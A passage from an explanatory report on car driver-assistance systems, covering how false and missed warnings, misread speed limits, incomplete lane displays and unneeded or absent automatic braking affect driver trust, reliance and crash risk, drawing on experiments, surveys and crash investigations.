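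Drivers did nothing in response to 98.3% of false alarms when most alarms were true, but only 60.7% when most were false. In the second case, they acted on about nine of the 24 false alarms. Lees and Lee's drivers braked for a similar share of random alarms, though mostly gently. Cummings and colleagues counted braking as a response only if it was about two and a half times as forceful as normal, and braking that hard could cause a rear-end crash in traffic. In a survey afterwards, their participants overestimated how well they had recognised false alarms.

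This result conflicts with the idea that false alarms only make people complacent about warnings. The frequency of the alarms may partly explain it. Someone doing arithmetic and hearing an alarm every 40 seconds may find it easier to react than to decide whether to react. A driver who hears one alarm per 100 miles might be more likely to be startled, or to have forgotten what the sound means.

### When the driver looks and sees no hazard

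A driver who doubts an alarm will probably look for the hazard before braking or steering. Lees and Lee cite earlier research suggesting that, after false alarms, drivers may act only once they have confirmed the cause themselves. This can delay their response even when the hazard is in plain view. If the hazard is hidden, they may dismiss a true alert.

A driver about to change lanes hears a blind spot warning, checks the mirror and sees an empty lane. The driver may assume that this is another false warning and pull out into a motorcycle that the mirror could not show. Blind spot warnings are meant to detect such vehicles.

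The driver's reasoning makes sense. If 9% of alerts are true and a glance in the mirror reveals half of all real hazards, the chance of a hazard after an alert and an empty mirror is about 5%. If half of all alerts are true, it is about 33%. A driver with the less reliable system who sees an empty mirror will therefore be right to doubt the warning about 19 times in 20. Dismissing these alerts can easily become a habit, which is dangerous because about 1 in 20 of them is real.

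Cummings and colleagues' results fit this account. One of their alarms warned of a vehicle approaching fast from behind, which drivers could not see by looking ahead. Correct responses to it fell from 86% in the drive where most alarms were true to 58% in the drive where most were false, and reactions slowed. Reaction times to lane departure warnings and to collision warnings for hazards ahead hardly changed. The evidence for the drop is limited because the simulator could not detect whether the driver had responded in about a fifth of the events involving a vehicle from behind. The alarm was also a new type that drivers would not have known from their own cars.

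People may also give good alerts too little weight. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students searched pictures for a digit with the help of coloured cues. Every group would have distinguished the pictures more accurately by always following the cues, because looking for themselves and then overruling the cues made their performance worse.

### Irritation can take weeks to appear

Short trials can make nuisance alerts look more acceptable than they are. Smith and Zhang describe an experiment in which Lerner and colleagues fitted cars with a device that gave random alerts. Even at four alerts an hour, drivers rated their annoyance at 3.85 on a scale where 5 meant "tolerable" and 9 "extremely annoying". One spoken alert an hour was about as annoying as four that used a plain sound. But the drivers earned $4 for each correct response to a genuine alert, an incentive that people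 don't have in everyday driving.

In early pilots of the American field test, drivers on supervised routes, and then four who kept a car for a week, described false alerts as fairly infrequent at rates of up to 9.8 alerts per 100 miles. Drivers in the main test had the cars for longer and received fewer alerts, about four per 100 miles among the first 15 drivers, but they tended to call the collision warning unreliable. They liked the adaptive cruise control in the same cars. Smith and Zhang suggest that the novelty had worn off and that drivers had begun to judge the system as something they might buy.

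### Speed warnings that misread the limit

Intelligent speed assistance exposes many more drivers to these problems. The European Union has required it in all new cars since July 2024. The law does not apply to new cars sold in Great Britain, but manufacturers fit the system to many of them anyway (Which?, *New car speed limiter laws takes effect next month*). If the system also slows the car, the driver can override it by pressing hard on the accelerator (RAC, *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*).

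Speed limit assist takes the limit from a camera, a digital map or both. According to a Which? consumer survey report, it can get the limit wrong when it picks up signs for a parallel road, unofficial signs or digital signs. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that EU approval requires a test over about 250 miles of mixed roads, in which the system must recognise the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance. It must also display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

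In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, measured how often three cars handled changes of speed limit correctly. The worst, an MG ZS, was correct for 91.3% of the distance but only 74.3% of the changes. The best, a BMW i5, was correct for 98.39% of the distance and 90.3% of the changes.

These two measures can differ widely because some limits apply for only a short distance. On a 100-mile route with four limits, one of which covers just eight miles, a system that misreads only that one is right for 92% of the distance but only 75% of the limits. Short stretches are often in villages or roadworks, where the correct limit may matter most. Thatcham says the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, so the results may not apply to the rest.

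All three cars in Thatcham's tests displayed speed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports Thatcham's view that repeated errors cause drivers to lose confidence and switch the system off. A misread limit can also make a linked adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate sharply. The tests measured accuracy but not how drivers reacted to errors.

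Some of the warnings that drivers dislike are correct. If a car misreads a 70 mph sign as 30 and chimes, that is a false alarm. If it chimes at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, the warning is correct, but a driver who thinks 33 is safe will find it unnecessary. Better cameras would remove only the false alarms. Most people in the Which? survey who had disabled speed assistance said they did not need it, which is a different complaint from saying that it is often wrong.

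### What drivers say they switch off

Surveys show that many drivers turn assistance systems off, but the proportion varies. In *Vehicle safety technology*, the road safety charity Brake reports that 35% of its respondents had switched off at least one safety feature. In the Which? survey, 42% had disabled lane keeping assistance, half of them because they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

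Professional drivers also switch off assistance systems. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on more than 500 truck drivers, of whom 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously and nearly one in five switched them off frequently. Lane keeping assistance was most often switched off, with 56% turning it off, followed by intelligent speed assistance.

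Drivers are more tolerant of a system that helps them without interrupting them often. Among the users surveyed in FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), 69% used adaptive cruise control frequently or always and 12.8% switched it off. Drivers choose to turn on cruise control for a journey, whereas speed warnings usually start with the car, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of irritation.

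These figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and they may refer to the wrong feature. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* puts the share who had turned off automatic emergency braking at 34% in the UK and 16% in Australia. The difference may be real, but some drivers may also have confused the braking with the warning that comes before it. Brake found that many drivers did not know which safety features their cars had.

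"Switched off" can also mean anything from off for one trip through roadworks to off for every journey. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* explains that lane keeping assistance usually comes back on the next time the car starts. To measure use, researchers would need records from the cars of how many miles people drove with each system off.

Annoyance is an even weaker guide to how drivers respond to warnings. In autotrade.ie's *Survey reveals majority of drivers recognise life-saving benefits of ADAS*, 23% of respondents found some features distracting, irritating or intrusive, while more than half said the systems had prevented collisions. Someone can be irritated by a chime and still slow down when it sounds. Drivers' stated willingness to accept warnings is no better a guide. In a 2025 American survey cited in IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test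 and Rating Protocol* (2026), more than 60% of drivers said they would accept sounds and visual warnings when they exceeded the limit, but their answers did not describe months of using a system that misreads signs.

The effect on crashes depends on who switches the system off and when. Suppose a warning prevents 20% of one type of crash when it is on, and drivers turn it off for a quarter of their mileage. If that mileage is as risky as the rest, the reduction falls from 20% to 15%. If the people who speed most are the most likely to silence the speed warning, more of the benefit is lost. None of these surveys links deactivation to crash records, so the size of the loss is unknown.

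### Later, graded and quieter alerts

Sounding an alert later reduces unnecessary alarms because an attentive driver has time to deal with the situation first, but it leaves an inattentive driver less time to react. Under Abe and colleagues' rule, a car approaching a stationary queue at 80 km/h gives an alert 64 metres away. If the designer assumes a reaction time of half a second, the distance falls to 53 metres. With that later alert, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes as hard as the rule assumes would hit the queue at about 41 km/h.

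Smith and Zhang describe a plan to avoid that choice by monitoring the driver. The car would delay or suppress the alert for someone watching the road and give it earlier to someone looking away. This should help if the monitoring is accurate, but a driver can face forward while thinking about something else. Lees and Lee also object that a more complex, adaptive system might miss hazards that are obvious to the driver, and that such mistakes are especially damaging to trust.

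Graded alerts start with a mild visual caution and become more urgent as the danger grows. In an experiment that Smith and Zhang report, drivers braked sooner with a two- or three-stage display than with a single-stage display or none. Three stages did not make them brake measurably sooner than two. Adding a graduated scale to the display gave no benefit and annoyed people more. Drivers in the field test seem to have found a similar staged display tolerable even though they disliked the warning system as a whole. But a driver looking at a phone may not see a visual caution, so the final stage still needs a sound or a vibration.

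Using fewer sounds might make a car less confusing without slowing the driver. Cummings and colleagues gave half their participants one master alarm for all hazards and the other half a different sound for each. Average response times were 1.079 and 1.078 seconds, respectively. The test had only four kinds of hazard, and participants had practised with the sounds shortly beforehand.

Lees and Lee recommend that designers focus on removing false alarms before unnecessary ones. For speed assistance, a Thatcham engineer quoted by Awan suggests filtering out speed limits that do not exist in the country where the car is being driven. This has few obvious drawbacks, but it would not catch a 30 mph sign that the car reads from a side road. Letting the driver exceed the limit by a few miles an hour before the chime sounds would remove many unnecessary alarms, but it would make mild speeding seem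 acceptable.

Autocar reports that Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, will drive each model about 1,200 miles on real roads in at least three European countries. Thatcham wants approval tests to score every change of speed limit. Both steps should expose misread signs, but a system could score well on accuracy and still chime often enough to make people turn it off. A limit on nuisance alerts would address that more directly. For forward collision warning, the J2400 guidelines cited by Smith and Zhang recommended fewer than one nuisance alert a week, far below the rate in the early field test.

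## Missing warnings: when drivers take silence to mean safety

A limit on nuisance alerts gives manufacturers a reason to make their systems less sensitive, but less sensitive systems miss more hazards. A missed warning does little harm if the driver is watching the road. But drivers check less after the system has been correctly silent many times. Someone who has changed lanes hundreds of times with the blind spot light off, and has never found a car there, has less and less reason to look over their shoulder. When the sensor eventually misses a motorcycle, the driver may not check the blind spot.

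### How much danger remains during silence

In the earlier example, where 100 of 100,000 approaches are dangerous, the system that detects 99% of the dangers misses one. It stays silent in nearly 99,000 approaches, so about 1 silent approach in 99,000 is dangerous.

Suppose the manufacturer then raises the threshold for an alert, so that the system detects 80% of the dangers and gives a false alert in 0.1% of the safe approaches. Drivers would probably prefer this version, because it cuts the false alerts from 999 to about 100. But it misses 20 dangers, so about 1 in 5,000 silent approaches is dangerous.

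| System | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Dangers without an alert | Chance of danger during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 999 | 9% | 1 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 100 | 44% | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| No system | None | No alerts | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The change makes alerts about five times as credible and silence about 20 times as dangerous.

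Silence is still reassuring with either system, since danger is less likely than it would be with no system at all. Whether the driver ends up safer depends on how much their own checking declines. Suppose a driver without a system overlooks 1% of dangers, which is one in this example, and suppose the same driver always responds in time to a true alert. With the less sensitive system, the benefit disappears once the driver overlooks 5% of the dangers that it misses, because 5% of 20 is also one. With the more sensitive system, the driver could overlook every missed danger and be no worse off than before. In general, the benefit is gone when the driver's rate of overlooking dangers during silence has risen by a factor of

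1 ÷ (1 − detection rate)

This factor is 5 at 80% detection and 100 at 99%. The assumption about alerts makes the more sensitive system look better than it is, though, because drivers who hear mostly false alarms may respond late to the true ones.

Experience corrects over-reliance very slowly. At 50 approaches a day, a driver would encounter a danger that the system missed about once every 100 days with the less sensitive system, and less than once in five years with the more sensitive one. Even then, a driver who was looking would brake and might not notice that no alert had sounded.

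### Waiting for an alarm that does not sound

Abe and colleagues ran a missing-alarm version of their simulator experiment with nine employees who had not taken part in the false-alarm version. The procedure was the same, except that in the seventh, eighth and ninth of the 15 trials the alarm did not sound when the car ahead braked.

Drivers took longest to brake in those three trials, which is unsurprising because they had lost a cue they were used to. But they also braked later than in three extra trials at the end, when the car had no warning system. This suggests that drivers had been waiting for the alarm instead of responding to the car in front.

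A short wait can cause a crash. At 80 km/h with a gap of 22 metres, a driver who brakes as hard as the car ahead has one second to react. A driver who takes half a second longer would hit that car at a closing speed of about 32 km/h.

Drivers who trusted the system more tended to delay braking longer, with one exception among the nine. Abe and colleagues take this as evidence that excessive trust slows braking when an alarm is missing. However, they define the delay by comparing the first five trials, when the alarm still worked, with the trials without a system. The delay therefore seems to reflect how long trusting drivers waited for an alarm that did come. This supports the idea of over-reliance but does not directly measure how drivers coped when the alarm failed to sound.

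Trust fell further after missing alarms than it had after false alarms in the other experiment. This comparison is tentative, because different people took part and the paper prints the same test statistic for it as for an earlier result, so one of the two may be a misprint. Each miss was also obvious in the simulator because a car braked hard directly ahead, whereas on a real road drivers would often not realise that an alarm should have sounded.

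The trials without a system always came last. By then the drivers had seen the car ahead brake 15 times, so practice could account for some of their faster braking. They also knew that no alarm would come.

### Do credible alerts make people rely more on silence?

If people treated alerts and silence as separate pieces of information, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). The students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when its value left a permitted range.

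One group had no help with the gauge. The others heard a spoken alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The aid prone to misses gave no false alarms but caught only eight failures. Both of these aids were therefore right 60% of the time.

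Misses did not reduce compliance. Students took 0.37 seconds to respond to a true alert from the aid prone to misses and 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took 1.69 seconds with the aid prone to false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students controlled the moving target while the aid was silent. A student who trusted the silence could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms could safely have done this, because it never missed a failure. Yet they controlled the target worse during silence than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance.

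Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may simply interrupt the other task. False alarms may be so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable, without distinguishing one kind of error from the other. Or people may look at the gauge during silence to be ready for the next alert, although this did not make their decisions faster.

Wiczorek and colleagues pointed out that the aids in such experiments made only one type of error, so either the alerts or the silence was always right. The lopsided result does not seem to depend on this, because it also appeared in their own experiment, where both the red and the green cues were sometimes wrong. Participants also learned after every picture whether the cue had been right, which should have made misses as noticeable as false alarms. This counts against the simplest explanation based on noticeability.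 Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them start checking again.

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later found the same asymmetry in people's decision thresholds and response times, but not in their confidence ratings. They conclude that reliance and compliance are separate but related forms of trust. This seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, although the reason for the asymmetry is still uncertain.

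When designers raise the threshold for a driver warning, the alerts become more credible, but the system also misses more hazards. These experiments suggest that people who believe the alerts will also rely more on the absence of an alert. Some drivers could therefore come to depend more on the system just as it becomes more likely to miss a hazard.

Nobody in these experiments was driving, however, and the miss-prone aid was far worse than anything a carmaker could sell. The students knew in advance what kind of error to expect from it, and they went along with its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed, so they hardly over-relied on it. The drivers Abe and colleagues tested are a better guide to how people respond to a system that usually works, because they had heard the alarm sound correctly in six trials before it failed.

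### A lane display that misses half of the poor conditions

Drivers could judge silence better if the dashboard showed when the sensors were working badly. Many cars with lane keeping assistance do show whether the system has detected the lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined how complete this display is, using about 11 hours of real driving in 13 car models: eight from Toyota and its Lexus brand, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. The recordings come from a collection of drives in which lane keeping is difficult, some made in rental cars around Tampa, Florida.

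Nobody had recorded whether the markings were really visible in each second, and the carmakers keep their perception software secret. Yang and colleagues therefore used a latent-class model, a method from medicine for judging several diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Their three "tests" were yes-or-no indications that could each be wrong: the car's own display, the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen, and whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds.

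The model assumes that every second is either degraded, meaning that the markings are hard to see, or not. It also assumes that the three signals make their errors independently. The probability that all three indicate trouble is then

π × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ + (1 − π) × b₁ × b₂ × b₃

where π is the share of seconds that are degraded, each a is the probability that a signal indicates trouble in a degraded second, and each b is the probability that it does so in any other second. Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of signals. Yang and colleagues found the values that best matched how often each combination occurred in the recordings.

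By this estimate, 13% of seconds were degraded. The car's display showed the markings as not detected in only 47% of those seconds, while the separate camera's confidence was low in 80%. In a direct count, the display showed "not detected" in 45% of the 4,054 seconds in which the camera's confidence was low.

| | All 13 models | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
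| Low-confidence episodes never shown as "not detected" | About half | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per driving hour with low confidence but the lane shown as detected | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

An episode here means at least two seconds of low camera confidence. When the display did change during an episode, it usually changed immediately, so the usual failure was no warning at all rather than a late one.

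The display gives the driver only a little information. In these difficult conditions, the markings were hard to see in 8% of the seconds when the display showed them as detected, compared with 13% of all seconds. Drivers would also struggle to learn when to doubt the display. Hyundai's showed "not detected" more often on faded markings than on clear ones, while Toyota's did the opposite.

In 78% of the silent seconds, when the camera had low confidence but the display showed the lane as detected, the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn at low speed. In the other 22%, the driver applied so little force to the wheel that the lane keeping system was probably steering. Over the next three seconds, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than it did when the driver was also not steering but the display and the camera agreed, after adjusting for speed, road curvature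 and car model. Without those adjustments, the car moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres in 46% of cases after a silent second and 6% otherwise.

Yang and colleagues did not measure trust or crashes. A driver who barely touches the wheel may still be watching the lane closely, and half a metre of movement within a wide lane may be harmless. The comparison of lane position also uses only 500 silent seconds. Its measurements came from the same camera system that had low confidence at the time, so some of the apparent movement could be noise. The difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, so noise is less likely to explain all of it.

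The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since glare or worn paint could confuse both cameras at once, and three signals are too few to test it. When Yang and colleagues allowed for various amounts of shared error, their estimate for the display fell from 47% to between 39% and 45%. The differences between makes are less certain, because the cars travelled on different roads and Honda contributed only one model. Still, the Honda result suggests that carmakers could make the display more complete than it is in most of these cars.

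### How drivers change their habits

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about the systems in their cars for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*. Behavioural adaptation is a change in behaviour that follows a safety measure but that its designers did not intend. Some drivers who trusted their blind spot warning had stopped looking over their shoulders. Others rarely checked the speedometer because they expected an alarm if they went too fast.

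These habits can cause trouble even when no system makes an error, because a driver who relies on warnings may use a car that doesn't give them. One participant was so used to blind spot indicators that, in a car without them, they took the absence of a light to mean the lane was clear. Another forgot that their son's car had no parking sensors and braked just before hitting a pole.

Not every adaptation was harmful. One driver kept further from the car ahead to avoid setting off the collision warning. Drivers can learn good habits from a warning if they treat it as a sign that they drove badly, rather than as permission to leave the checking to the car.

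The interviews show what drivers may do, but not how many do it or how often. Participants described their own behaviour, and sometimes their partner's, from memory. Some had hardly used the systems in their cars, and others may have been reluctant to admit bad habits.

Records from cars avoid some of these problems. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* describes a study in which Ashish Agarwal and two colleagues analysed sensor data from 195,743 vehicles that one large carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019. They compared cars with and without particular warnings, allowing for other vehicle features and driver demographics.

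Cars with blind spot detection had 6.76% fewer hard-braking events a day and 9.34% fewer speeding events. Cars with lane departure and forward collision warnings had 5.65% more hard braking and 5.34% more speeding. Both effects grew with time. Speeding fell 0.40% with each extra month of blind spot detection and rose 0.32% with each extra month of lane departure warnings.

Agarwal thinks the difference comes from how urgent the warnings are. A driver has to react to a collision warning immediately, with no time to reflect, and may then take more risks because the car seems safer. A blind spot light leaves time to think, so the driver may learn from it.

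That explanation is plausible, but the data do not include what drivers were thinking. Some of the extra hard braking may have been correct responses to collision warnings, which would be a benefit. The extra speeding is harder to explain that way and looks more like risk compensation, in which people drive less cautiously because they feel protected. Drivers were also not randomly assigned their cars, so the people who chose each feature may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

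The improvement with blind spot detection is compatible with the interviews, in which drivers admitted skipping shoulder checks. Speeding and hard braking don't measure where a driver looks before changing lanes, so a person could drive more slowly and still depend too much on the warning light.

### Do warnings still prevent crashes?

Crash statistics show whether a warning's benefits outweigh any over-reliance on it. Claims Journal (2012) reported early insurance data in which lane departure warning seemed to do more harm than good and blind spot detection had no clear effect. Jessica Cicchino's later studies of police reports, described in IIHS's *Status Report*, found that lane departure warning prevented crashes and that blind spot detection prevented lane-change crashes. These findings don't rule out that some drivers check less, because a system can prevent more crashes than it causes.

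More recent American figures for lane departure warning are less encouraging. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the American government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with lane departure warning alone did not have significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. Cars that also had lane keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries.

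Over-reliance could explain why the warning alone had no clear effect, but drivers may also have ignored the chime or switched it off. PARTS had data on which features each car was built with, but not on whether they were on at the time of the crash. The study also left out sideswipes, because the records did not show which car had left its lane first. If the warning prevents many of those, its total benefit is larger than this result suggests.

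None of these estimates would capture crashes in which a driver used to blind spot warnings borrows an older car without them and forgets to look over their shoulder. The comparison counts such a crash against the car without the system, which makes the system look slightly better than it is. These crashes may be rare, but they should matter most while households have cars both with and without the warnings.

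Forward collision warning is now difficult to assess separately from automatic emergency braking. Cars with both had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle ahead, but too few newer models had the warning alone for PARTS to analyse them. The 49.1% therefore includes both crashes that drivers avoided after an alert and crashes that the car avoided by braking for them.

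## Automatic braking that is unneeded or fails to happen

A false warning changes the car's speed only if the driver reacts to it, whereas automatic emergency braking acts without the driver. A car that brakes hard for a shadow slows down whether or not its driver trusts the system, and the driver behind has to react. A failure to brake does most harm when the driver expected the car to brake. A driver who was already watching the road and ready to brake is in much the same position as in a car without the system.

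### From detection to brake pressure

A camera or radar first has to detect an object. Software then classifies it, for example as a vehicle, a pedestrian or an overhead sign, and estimates the risk of a collision. One common measure of this risk is the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The software applies the brakes only if its confidence that the hazard is real reaches a threshold.

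A simple way to set the threshold is to brake when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

where p is the probability that the hazard is real, B is the harm that braking for a real hazard prevents, and C is the harm that braking for nothing causes. If a needless emergency stop does one-twentieth as much harm as a needed one prevents, the car should brake once p exceeds about 5%. If a needless chime does only a thousandth as much harm as a useful one prevents, the car should sound it once p exceeds about 0.1%. Real designs are more complicated, partly because C is much higher with a lorry close behind. But the formula shows why a car may warn the driver about an object and not brake for it.

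In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, radar alone can trigger a collision warning for a moving object, but emergency braking requires high confidence from the camera and radar together, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it picks up reflections from bridges and other fixed structures, which can look like stationary obstacles.

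Requiring the radar and camera to agree before the car brakes prevents many needless stops but also makes the car miss some real hazards. Suppose a car passes 100,000 harmless fixed objects for every 100 stationary vehicles in its lane. Its radar detects 95 of the vehicles but mistakes 1% of the harmless objects for hazards, so braking on radar alone would cause 1,000 needless stops. If the camera must also confirm each hazard, and it confirms 80% of the vehicles the radar has found and 1% of the radar's mistakes, needless stops fall to 10, but the car brakes for only 76 of the 100 vehicles instead of 95. If darkness halved the share of vehicles the camera confirms to 40%, the car would brake for 38.

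Something similar seems to have happened in one of the two fatal Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated. The system detected a stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably by radar alone, and did not brake.

### Ford's 65 mph rule

Above 65 mph, the same Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles, which Ford defined as those that the sensors had never detected moving. It could still respond to a car ahead that braked to a halt while the sensors were tracking it, but not to one that had stopped before coming into range.

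Ford told the NTSB it was worried that the system might mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and about how sudden, needless braking would affect surrounding traffic. The system is more likely to pick the wrong object from further away, and it has to pick from further away when the car is moving faster. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 83 metres to stop from 50 mph and 163 metres from 70 mph.

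That is a reasonable engineering argument, but the rule is hard for a driver to discover. Ford warned owners in the manual that adaptive cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention that it would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A driver who has felt the car slow for stationary queues at 50 mph has no obvious reason to think it won't do so at 70 mph. Inagaki would call this mistake overrating the system's performance.

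A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up distance needed for stopping. Suppose a driver at 70 mph expects the cruise control to start slowing gently 163 metres before a stationary queue, but it does not. If the driver waits two seconds, takes another second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car stops about eight metres short of the queue. If the driver waits three seconds instead, the car hits the queue at about 43 mph.

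Drivers could not rely on emergency braking to catch this mistake. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's top speed, although it might perform worse at night. Yet Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems using radar and cameras to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake when travelling at high speed in the dark.

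Good test results could add to the confusion. The Mach-E performed well in tests by three safety organisations, but none of them tested it with a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph, and two tested emergency braking at no more than 25 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, one of those two, raised its test speed to 43 mph in 2025. A buyer who sees a top rating has little reason to suspect that it does not cover motorway speeds.

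### When the car brakes for nothing

The most direct danger of unneeded braking is a collision from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a nonexistent hazard, with another car one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars collide about 3.4 seconds after the first car starts braking, at a closing speed of around 27 mph. The first driver may have been fully attentive throughout. If the gap is two seconds instead, the cars do not collide.

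The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, and the investigation was still open in late 2026. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' association magazine, reports 18 complaints of emergency braking without an obstacle, with some trucks coming to a complete stop in their lane. These complaints do not establish how often false braking happens per mile or whether the system was at fault each time.

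Truck drivers have also told regulators about false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend. A guardrail can trigger braking because it is briefly straight ahead of the truck, even though the truck is about to turn away from it.

Hard braking can also make a driver lose control. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how Carrie Moore's truck braked for no reason on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. This is one driver's account in an opinion piece against new mandates, but the mechanism is plausible because braking that is safe on dry tarmac may exceed the tires' grip on snow. In a car, a startled driver could add to the danger by swerving to avoid an obstacle that is not there.

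A driver may respond to false braking by switching the system off, which removes its protection in a later emergency. In the Mach-E, drivers could switch emergency braking off, but it came back on the next time they started the car. This limits the harm from one moment of annoyance, though a driver could still switch it off each time they started the car. Ford did not let drivers switch off the collision warning, which could do less damage than emergency braking if it activated by mistake.

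### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Two deaths in October 2025 may have resulted from unneeded braking, but nobody has established that. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) gives the Florida Highway Patrol's account of the first. At about 9.27 p.m. on 6 October, a Tesla was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 near Lake Mary, Florida. One approaching truck changed lanes in time, but a second swerved and still hit the back of the car, killing the car's 43-year-old driver. It was unclear why he had stopped.

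The second crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup hit a Tesla from behind and killed the Tesla's driver. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert (2026), a writer for the electric vehicle website Electrek, matched this crash to a redacted report that Tesla had sent to NHTSA. The report described a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a freeway lane in clear weather, with its driver assistance "Verified Engaged". Lambert had already linked the Florida crash to a similar filing.

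The police account confirms that the Florida car was stationary in a live lane. The filings, if Lambert has matched them correctly, indicate that both cars were using partial automation. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says more cautiously that the filings suggest a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. Crashes are reportable if the system was on within that window, but it can be on then without having caused the car to stop.

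The car might instead have stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and no longer responded. The stop would then have been a deliberate response to a real problem, although a live freeway lane would still be a very dangerous place to stop. HotNews.ro's *Mașini Tesla puse pe autopilot s-au oprit în mijlocul autostrăzii în SUA* notes that Tesla drivers have complained for years about "phantom braking", or braking for no apparent reason, and that it is the subject of lawsuits in the United States and Australia. Those complaints make it reasonable to suspect unneeded braking in these two crashes, but they are not evidence of what happened in either one.

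Tesla told the regulator that it holds data from the Mesa car's event recorder and its wireless data system. Those records might show how long the car had been stationary and whether the driver had touched the pedals.

### Overriding the brakes

A driver who can cancel an unneeded action in time may be able to prevent a crash. Drivers usually have enough time when the car slows gently by itself, as in the example of the misread 30 mph sign.

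Emergency braking leaves far less time. In the earlier example of two cars one second apart at 70 mph, the first driver would have to cancel the braking within about 2.6 seconds to avoid the collision. In that time, they would have to notice the braking, check that the road was clear and decide that the system was wrong. A driver who was already looking ahead might manage it, but someone looking at a phone almost certainly would not.

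An override also lets the driver cancel braking that is needed. Suppose 90 of every 100 emergency stops are for real hazards, and drivers cancel half of the needless stops but only 5% of the needed ones. They would cancel five needless stops and four or five needed ones. If a needed stop prevents 20 times as much harm as a needless one causes, these overrides would make things worse overall. The result would be different if the system were usually wrong or drivers hardly ever cancelled a needed stop.

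The case for "hard protection", which the driver cannot override, is therefore strongest for brief emergency actions by a very accurate system. During longer actions the driver has more time to judge correctly, and a system that cannot be overridden could keep a car at low speed on a fast road because it misread one sign. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project took a more cautious approach, and one of its guidelines, listed by Inagaki, is that the driver should be able to override any assistance system while it is acting.

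A driver who mistakenly overrides automatic braking loses the benefit of one intervention, whereas switching the system off removes the benefit of every intervention until it comes back on.

### Do drivers rely on emergency braking?

Inagaki thinks drivers are unlikely to over-rely on emergency braking. Kinosada, Kobayashi and Shinohara (2021) tested this indirectly in *Trusting Other Vehicles’ Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* by studying what drivers do when they believe another car has emergency braking.

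Participants drove a simulated car at 60 km/h, without assistance, through junctions with no traffic lights. At each junction, another car approached from the right and a collision seemed imminent. Participants had right of way, but they had learned in an earlier session that other drivers rarely gave way. They had to keep the accelerator fully pressed for as long as possible, but could brake if necessary.

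For one set of junctions, the researchers told participants that the approaching cars had automatic emergency braking, and showed them an animation of it preventing a crash. For the other set, they said the cars did not have it. In fact, none of the cars had it, and they all behaved the same way. The researchers ran the experiment first with experienced drivers and then with novices.

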